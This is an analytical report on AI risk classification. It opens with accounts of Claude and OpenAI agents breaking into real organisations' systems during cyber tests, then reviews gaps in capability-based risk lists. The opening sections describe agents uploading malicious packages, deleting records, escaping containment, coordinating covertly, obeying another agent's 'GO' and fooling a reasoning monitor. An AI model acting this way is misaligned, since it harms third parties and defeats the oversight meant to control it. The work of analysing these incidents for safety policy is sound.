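In 2026 Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cyber tests that an outside partner had built for Anthropic. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and a computer to break into, with a hidden piece of text to find as proof. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration it did. They also didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. Anthropic analysed four incidents in September, which involved seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each:

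- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
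- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Classified **by time**, the risk is present because the harm has already happened. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, so the risk was present for months before anyone knew. A developer that learns a risk is present should tell the people affected and look for more cases. Anthropic did both, eventually searching about 481 million transcripts without finding another incident as serious. Classifying the risk as present doesn't help Anthropic decide how to prevent another incident.

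The classification **by cause** changed within about six weeks. On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation. The OECD incident monitor's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, similarly attributes the break-ins to a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests. By September Anthropic had concluded that two forms of misalignment also contributed. The models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, which it calls recklessness.

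Anthropic changed its mind partly because of an experiment in which researchers went back to a point in a transcript, altered the evidence in front of the model and ran it again from there. If Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it mistook them for simulations, stronger signs that they were real should have stopped it. Those signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but treated it as covered by the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

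The same mistake in setting up the test therefore exposed different faults in different models. Asking whether a human or an AI was the cause would miss this, but changing one contributing factor at a time can show which ones mattered.

A fifth case is harder to blame entirely on the configuration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it access.

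The incidents clearly belong under cyber offence when classified by capability domain. It is arguable whether they also count as loss of control in the EU Code's sense. Nobody at Anthropic knew for weeks or months what these models had done, and people can't reliably direct a model when they don't know what it is doing. But the models kept to their assigned exercises, acted alone and didn't conceal what they did, and there is no sign that anyone tried to stop one and failed. "Loss of oversight" would be a more accurate name. Loss of control is a worse outcome that might follow if a model less open about its actions behaved the same way.

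Each label points to a different remedy:

| Label | Remedy it suggests | Evidence from these incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Present risk | Notify those affected and search old records | Uncovered further cases, but can't prevent new ones alone |
| Human misconfiguration | Isolate test environments and set rules for outside partners | Anthropic believes isolation would have prevented all four |
| Biased reasoning and recklessness | Change the training, and test models on tasks with no permitted solution | In a replica, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, against 80% for Mythos 5 |
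| Cyber offence | Add filters that block attacks | Filters on a released model would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth |
| Loss of control | Monitor the model live, with the power to stop it | New live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in later tests |

Isolation is probably the easiest of these safeguards to apply and would have been enough here, but relying on it alone is a poor strategy because deployed agents often need internet access to be useful. Testers deliberately switch off filters against cyberattacks, since they can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to. Measuring this capability therefore meant running a capable model with fewer safeguards than customers have. A list of capability domains should include testing among the settings where each risk could arise.

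Monitoring wasn't fully reliable either. One monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's references to a simulation misled the monitor too.

The 30% figure is difficult to interpret. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and in the replica they were right. Anthropic can't ethically repeat the experiment on a real company. The original incidents are better evidence in one respect, because they involved real systems, but they were rare. The first three involved six runs among about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, or roughly one run in 23,500. This rate is so far below 80% mainly because the replica recreated the unusual conditions that brought out the behaviour and because the transcripts came from several models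 and tasks, so neither number measures Mythos 5's general propensity for it.

Mowshowitz is harsher about monitoring, arguing that Anthropic's argument for low risk depends on noticing when its models misbehave, yet the company found these cases only after OpenAI's troubles prompted it to look back. This is a strong objection to relying on the monitoring Anthropic had in July, but a weaker one to relying on the live monitors it has added since. So far, though, the company has tested those monitors mostly on behaviour it already knew about.

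### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The breach at Hugging Face in July also began with cyber tests and reduced safeguards, but the models did more. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to be isolated found previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's systems and got online; nobody had left internet access open by mistake. The agents left messages for one another and divided up the work, and some called themselves a "swarm". They entered Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to their test, and later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, more than a week after the attack on Hugging Face began.

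Some agents refused to take part. One hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. The test itself gave agents a reason to keep going. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Many agents already had the correct answer but kept attacking a real company, with no gain in score, because they wrongly believed the automatic grader would also check how they had found the answer.

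OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) again attributes the incident to a malfunction during testing. In a cause-based taxonomy, it therefore looks much like the Claude incidents. The differences show up only if an analyst records the ingredients separately:

| | Claude incidents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| How the models got online | Through a misconfiguration | By exploiting unknown flaws |
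| Number of agents | One in each run | Many, pooling their work |
| Propensity | Biased reasoning and recklessness | Cheating, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and adopting other agents' goals |
| Missing safeguards | Isolation and live monitoring | Monitoring, normal product safeguards and a quick response to early signs |

Loss of control is a better description of the OpenAI case, because the agents got round controls that were working as designed and no human directed them. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that current capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", but does not quite say that this was one. Its staff stopped the agents once they understood what was happening.

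Agents that pool their work complicate capability thresholds. Developers usually test one agent, or a group they have set up to cooperate. OpenAI says communication amplified the agents' abilities well beyond what any of them might have achieved alone, so a single agent's score would have understated what the group could do. A threshold for autonomy should specify how many copies of the model the test allows and whether they can communicate.

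OpenAI had also missed a warning from inside the company. In late May, a team noticed agents leaving messages and getting online, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp the significance. Later checks showed that OpenAI's current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Neither the monitoring nor the pause rule depends on having rated the model correctly.

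In August, OpenAI said it had to go beyond its Preparedness Framework and named monitoring, alignment and security as the basis of its new approach. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and wants the framework to reflect both what future models can do and "the environments in which they operate". In effect, OpenAI is adding propensity and affordances to a framework organised around capability.

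When the new rules apply still depends on capability, since the monitoring requirement starts with models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reasonable because a company can measure capability early, then use the model's behaviour and surroundings to help decide which safeguards it needs. The company has to recheck both whenever an agent gets new tools or collaborators, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

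The harder part is deciding how much evidence of alignment is enough. In August OpenAI was holding back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence, but neither of its posts that month gives a standard for that evidence to meet.

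## Checking a list of capability domains for omissions

A developer can thoroughly test every domain on its list and still miss a risk the list omits. A reviewer can look for gaps by comparing the list with published risks, recorded incidents, and the priorities of experts and lawmakers. The EU Code's four specified risks (CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) are a convenient example because every signatory has to assess them.

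### Mapping the list onto 24 kinds of harm

The AI Risk Repository sorts published risks into 24 subdomains of harm, and Slattery and colleagues report the share of coded risks in each. Before counting, the reviewer needs a rule for deciding when a specified risk covers a subdomain.

Under a strict rule, a subdomain counts only if its definition is mainly about one of the four risks. CBRN and cyber offence both match the subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Harmful manipulation matches the one for disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, and loss of control matches the one for AI pursuing its own goals. The subdomain for dangerous capabilities also counts, since its definition lists abilities behind all four risks.

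A looser rule also counts a subdomain if its definition mentions something that a specified risk includes. Under this rule, fraud qualifies because its definition covers targeted manipulation. Overreliance on AI also qualifies, because someone could exploit a user's trust to manipulate them.

| Rule | Subdomains counted, with their share of coded risks | Number out of 24 | Total share |
|---|---|---|---|
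| Strict | Disinformation, surveillance and influence (6%); cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (5%); AI pursuing its own goals (7%); dangerous capabilities (5%) | 4 | 23% |
| Looser | The same four, plus attacks on AI systems (7%); loss of consensus reality (1%); fraud and targeted manipulation (5%); overreliance (4%); loss of human agency (3%); multi-agent risks (3%) | 10 | 46% |

The totals are sums of rounded figures, so they may be off by a few points. Changing the rule doubles the coverage even though the Code stays the same. A still looser rule, counting any harm that one of the four could lead to, would include nearly every harm, since a cyberattack can expose medical records and a model out of control could do almost any kind of damage. A reviewer should therefore write down the rule before counting, and be suspicious of a coverage figure reported without one.

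Even the strict figure overstates the list's coverage, because it counts whole subdomains as covered. The subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons includes autonomous weapons such as armed drones, and the one for influence includes mass surveillance, but the Code specifies neither.

The looser rule still leaves out 14 subdomains, which hold about 53% of the coded risks. They include everything under discrimination and toxicity and under socioeconomic and environmental harm, as well as privacy, false information and unreliability. These shares measure how often people have written about each risk, not how dangerous it is. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm make up 5% of the entries, for example, but 60% of the documents mention them, second only to unfair discrimination at 63%. The names of the 14 subdomains are more useful than their share, because the reviewer can ask the developer why each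 one is missing.

### Comparing the list with recorded incidents

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort the incidents in the AI Incident Database into the Repository's categories. In one version of the tracker, 426 incidents (35%) involved malicious actors, and 329 of those were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The other 97, about 8% of all incidents, fell under disinformation, surveillance, influence, cyberattacks or weapons.

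The strict rule also counts two subdomains, dangerous capabilities and AI pursuing its own goals. Both are in the system safety and failures domain, which had 22% of incidents, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes the "overwhelming majority" of that domain to a lack of capability or robustness. Even if a fifth of the domain's incidents belonged to the two subdomains, the EU's four risks would match only about 12% of all incidents. The looser rule also counts fraud, which raises the share to at least 35%.

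Fraud is therefore the largest omission by this measure, and much of it now involves faked media. Systems that generate images, voices or video account for about half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. A capability list could include the ability to imitate a particular person's voice well enough to fool their family, which a tester could measure before release. Lists like OpenAI's leave fraud out because a single case does too little damage to meet their definitions of severe harm, but a bank drawing up its own list might reasonably put fraud first.

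Incident counts are a poor guide to rare catastrophes. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, which would make this one of the worst risks on any list, but there is about a 90% chance that ten years of records would contain no such attack. The tracker covers about 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, and an attack like this would add only one. Sorting incidents by severity would make the attack stand out once it was recorded, but wouldn't help before then.

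Slow harms are almost as hard to find in the database. Socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 19% of the risks in the Repository, but the tracker has no more than three such incidents in any year. A gradual fall in wages across an industry is harder to record than a voice-cloning scam because there is no single event to submit.

The database also depends on somebody noticing and disclosing the harm. That can take months when the harm happens during testing, as it did with one of the break-ins by Claude models.

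Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, partly because of more media attention. Reports of malicious use grew eightfold from 2022. In more than a third of the incidents since 2023, nobody knows whose AI was involved. A developer that searches the database only for its own name may therefore miss harm that its models caused.

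### Comparing the list with experts and existing rules

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the Repository's 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons before revising their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the years to 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once assuming nobody would take new measures against AI risks, and once assuming cost-effective measures. In answer to a separate question, they named their three greatest concerns.

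Laws and standards are another source to compare a list against. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes an April update in which researchers rated over 1,000 governance documents for the same 24 risks. The table shows the top five risks in each ranking and how many of those five the EU's four risks cover under the strict rule.

| Ranking | Top five | Covered by the EU's four |
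|---|---|---|
| Experts: expected severity without new measures | Dangerous capabilities; competitive dynamics; cyberattacks and weapons; power centralisation; false information | 2 |
| Experts: chance of catastrophe despite cost-effective measures | Dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, and environmental harm (12% each); inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation (11% each) | 2 |
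| Experts: share naming it among their top three concerns | Cyberattacks and weapons (27%); power centralisation (24%); disinformation and influence, loss of consensus reality, and dangerous capabilities (22% each) | 3 |
| Governance documents: number covering it | Attacks on AI systems; governance failure; lack of capability or robustness; privacy; lack of transparency | 0 |

The clearest omission is power centralisation, meaning that AI concentrates wealth and control in a few hands. It appears in all three expert rankings, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists it among the five risks that the fewest governance documents cover. Environmental harm is a similar case, although only one of the expert rankings includes it. The EU Code mentions both only as examples for providers to consider in their own search for risks.

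The comparison can also raise doubts about domains already on a list. AI pursuing its own goals, the closest match for loss of control, doesn't appear in any of the four rankings. Its absence would be a weak reason to drop loss of control, since the experts still gave AI pursuing its own goals about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe without new measures, and 9% with them.

These percentages are rough, because people who have to spread points over five boxes may put a few in the last one whatever the risk. Even with cost-effective measures, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030. If the risks were independent, that would imply at least a 71% chance of one or more catastrophes by then. Saeri and colleagues didn't estimate this combined probability, and they point out that the outcomes are probably correlated. The order within the first row also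 means little, because the scores there range only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5.

The governance ranking has different weaknesses. Most of the documents are American, and many are proposals that never became law. A language model did the rating, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model misapplied the term "governance failure", so that risk's high rank is unreliable.

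All of these comparisons also use the Repository's categories, and some of the same researchers worked on several of them. If a danger has no place among the 24 subdomains, none of the checks will reveal it. A reviewer should therefore include at least one list by other people. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) sets out a separate taxonomy of 29 risks and compares it with 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and declarations. Two subjects didn't fit cleanly into any of the 29: agents that act in the world without supervision, and the coordination of several countries' responses to an AI emergency. After the summer of 2026, the lack of a category for unsupervised agents looks like a serious omission.

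### Harms that a capability test doesn't detect

Power centralisation can't simply be added to the list as a fifth capability, because no test score would show that a model had reached a dangerous level of it. Several other omissions have the same problem, for different reasons.

Some harms require only ordinary ability from a model and become serious because so many people use it. Booth reports that incidents involving people's relationships with AI, including delusions that chatbots brought on, rose in 2025. Suppose a chatbot worsens a delusion in one of every 100,000 users. A trial with 10,000 people would have a 90% chance of finding no cases, but a product with 500 million users would have about 5,000. That number would grow with the number of users, but not with the model's skill at biology or hacking.

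Discrimination, such as language models' prejudice against African American English, works in a similar way. Suppose a model rejects 20% of qualified applicants from one group and 22% from another. A tester would need about 6,500 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This test is feasible, but it measures a propensity, and the problem doesn't begin at any particular level of ability. The European Commission's text of the Code does list the number of users as a source of risk, and it treats a risk that grows with a model's reach as more likely to be systemic.

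Unreliability is almost the opposite of a dangerous capability, so a developer that looks only at capability thresholds will count a model's errors as evidence of safety. The bad advice that models gave novices in the laboratory trial was mildly reassuring to someone assessing the danger of bioweapons, but the same mistakes could hurt a patient if they were made in a hospital laboratory.

The share of recorded incidents due to unreliability has fallen every year since 2021, but that doesn't show such failures are becoming rarer. If the share halved while the total number of reports tripled, there would be 50% more reports of unreliability. AI that makes fewer mistakes may still do more harm overall if people trust it with more important work.

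Other harms arise only when several systems interact. Slattery and colleagues give the example of driving models that had learned either American or Indian conventions for making way for emergency vehicles. The models shared the goal of clearing a path, but together they blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios. Testing each model only among drivers with the same habits could easily have missed this. Ten models from ten companies make 45 pairs to test, plus larger groups, and it isn't obvious which company should pay to test a pair. The Code lists collusion and poor coordination between models as sources of risk, but it has no specified risk for them.

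### Gradual disempowerment and accumulating harms

Changes that take years and involve the whole of society are the hardest to test for. Kulveit and colleagues describe one such danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), starting from the observation that economies, governments and cultures have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives people influence even where they have few formal rights, because they can strike, refuse an order or take their money elsewhere.

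If AI can do work more cheaply than people, each institution has a good reason to rely on people a little less. A company that keeps its staff may lose business to one that doesn't. As people become less necessary, governments and companies have less reason to serve their interests, and voting or consumer choice may become weaker checks. Losing influence in one area can also make people more likely to lose it in another. For instance, companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence politics, and a government that relies on those companies for revenue has less reason to resist. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could eventually lose their influence for good, even if no AI seizes power and nobody intends the result.

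This may already be happening on a small scale inside AI companies. Anthropic tests how well its models can substitute for its own researchers to judge whether AI research is about to speed up. But researchers who are hard to replace have the power to refuse work they think is dangerous, and they lose that power as the models get better at replacing them. The test is therefore also relevant to disempowerment, though no threshold uses it for that purpose.

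One objection is that people can keep political power without being economically useful. Pensioners in many democracies don't work, but they vote in large numbers and politicians court them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on everybody else's work and taxes, so the example doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone were needed. The disagreement is mostly about whether laws and elections are enough to protect people's influence, or whether they protect it only as long as governments need people's cooperation. Nobody can settle that by testing a model, and there is no close historical precedent.

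The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). Most discussion of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, concerns a decisive event such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions from AI build up and interact. They wear down a society's ability to recover until it collapses after a shock it could once have survived.

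Suppose a country has a 99% chance of containing a certain AI-assisted cyberattack. Years of faked news then reduce trust in official warnings, and the chance of containing the attack falls to 90%. Job losses cut tax revenue and the budget for emergency services, and the chance falls to 80%. The risk that the country fails to contain the attack has risen from 1% to 20%, although the attacker's model is no more capable than before and would score the same on a cyber test.

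Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a final shock, so it is a separate danger that a capability list leaves out. If Kasirzadeh is right, omitting everyday harms also makes the estimates for the listed domains less accurate, because these harms affect how much damage a cyberattack or an epidemic would do.

Both arguments are hard to check because almost any bad trend could count as evidence for them, and neither includes a date or a level at which the process becomes irreversible. That is a good reason not to write a capability threshold for them, but wages, trust in public institutions and the ownership of computing power are still worth monitoring.

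### Do other policies cover the omitted harms?

Developers can reasonably defend short lists. OpenAI, like the drafters of the EU Code, relies on other policies for the harms it leaves out. A short list also keeps attention on the worst risks, and a company that tracked all 24 kinds would probably track most of them badly.

To check whether another policy actually covers a harm, a reviewer can ask whether that policy sets its own threshold, whether it requires a test, and whether anyone has to publish the result.

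The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the EU Code. It describes thresholds for weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, AI research and models acting against people's wishes, but none for discrimination, users' mental health or ordinary unreliability. It found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

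xAI's framework is interesting because its thresholds have numbers. The company aims for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a public test called MASK. Half is a very lenient limit, but dishonesty is a propensity, so xAI has shown that a developer can set a numerical limit for something other than ability. It could do the same for the gap between groups of job applicants, or for how often a chatbot agrees with a delusion.

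xAI also provides a test of the claim that other policies are enough. In late December 2025, about four months after the date of the framework, an update to its Grok model let users make sexualised images of real women and children. One estimate that Booth cites put the output at 6,700 images an hour, or about 160,000 a day. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and the UK's media regulator opened an investigation. xAI then limited image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked the editing of real people into revealing clothing. So other rules did apply, but they took effect after the harm, whereas a threshold could have delayed the update.

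Franklin's comparison suggests that this pattern is common. Each document got a score from 0 (no mention of a risk) to 3 (specific provisions and a way to enforce them).

| | Alignment and control | Security and conflict | Human and societal | Economic and systemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Google DeepMind's framework | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 21 documents | 1.04 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

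The average scores in the last two columns are lower than those in the first two, so other policies do not make up for what the companies' frameworks leave out. Franklin grouped the 29 risks into eight areas, and only 2% of the 168 combinations of document and area (three or four) got a 3. Nearly all of these were in the EU AI Act and the EU's law on online platforms.

Franklin concludes that companies cover the risks that overlap with their commercial interests and ignore those they contribute to, such as market concentration. The pattern is consistent with this, but Franklin also gives a more innocent explanation, that people write rules for the dangers they already have tools to deal with. A laboratory can run a safety test but has no particular expertise in unemployment.

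The scores are a limited test of the developers' reply because they are one person's judgements and cover the companies' safety frameworks, not their usage policies, which forbid things like fraud and harassment. Those policies matter, but they bind the customer rather than the developer, as a threshold does, and they can help only when a user breaks a rule. Nobody breaks a rule when a chatbot gives a wrong answer by mistake, when two driving systems block a road, or when thousands of companies each replace a few workers.

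Publication requirements don't fill the gap either. The EU and California both require developers to report incidents, but Booth notes that only the most serious or safety-critical ones qualify. A chatbot that slightly worsens many users' health might never cause a reportable incident.

The claim that a short list covers the most severe risks also needs qualification. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, three of the five risks that experts judged most likely to cause catastrophe even with cost-effective measures were environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. The experts may be wrong, but developers can't cite a consensus that these risks are minor. Experts also gave developers of general-purpose AI high or primary responsibility for nearly all of the 24 risks, which makes it harder to argue that the omitted ones are someone else's responsibility.

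The developers have a point about the choice of tools, though. Saeri and colleagues themselves say that safeguards on a model can't resolve the forces behind inequality and concentrated power, which they assign to competition policy, labour protection and similar fields. Adding "power centralisation" to a list of capabilities would require a safety team to test for something it can't measure or fix. But the developers' reply is weak where they suggest that someone else is already dealing with the problem.

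A reviewer can deal with this by keeping a separate record of the risks that the capability list leaves out. For each risk, the record should list a measure to watch and someone who could act on it.

| Omitted risk | What to watch | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to users' mental health | Rate of harmful conversations, multiplied by the number of users | Developer |
| Discrimination | Difference in outcomes between groups, in a sample large enough to detect it | Developer, and the company using the model |
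| Unreliability | Error rate in the actual job, and how often people catch the errors | The company using the model |
| Interaction between systems | Joint simulations with other companies' models, and shared reports of near misses | Developers together, or a regulator |
| Power centralisation and job losses | Ownership of computing power, market shares, employment and wages | Competition and labour authorities |

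The first three rows could have numerical limits now, and a developer could publish its results with each new model. For the fourth, people first have to build the simulations and agree on who pays for them. For the last row, the developer would mainly contribute information that only it has, such as which jobs its customers are using the model to replace.
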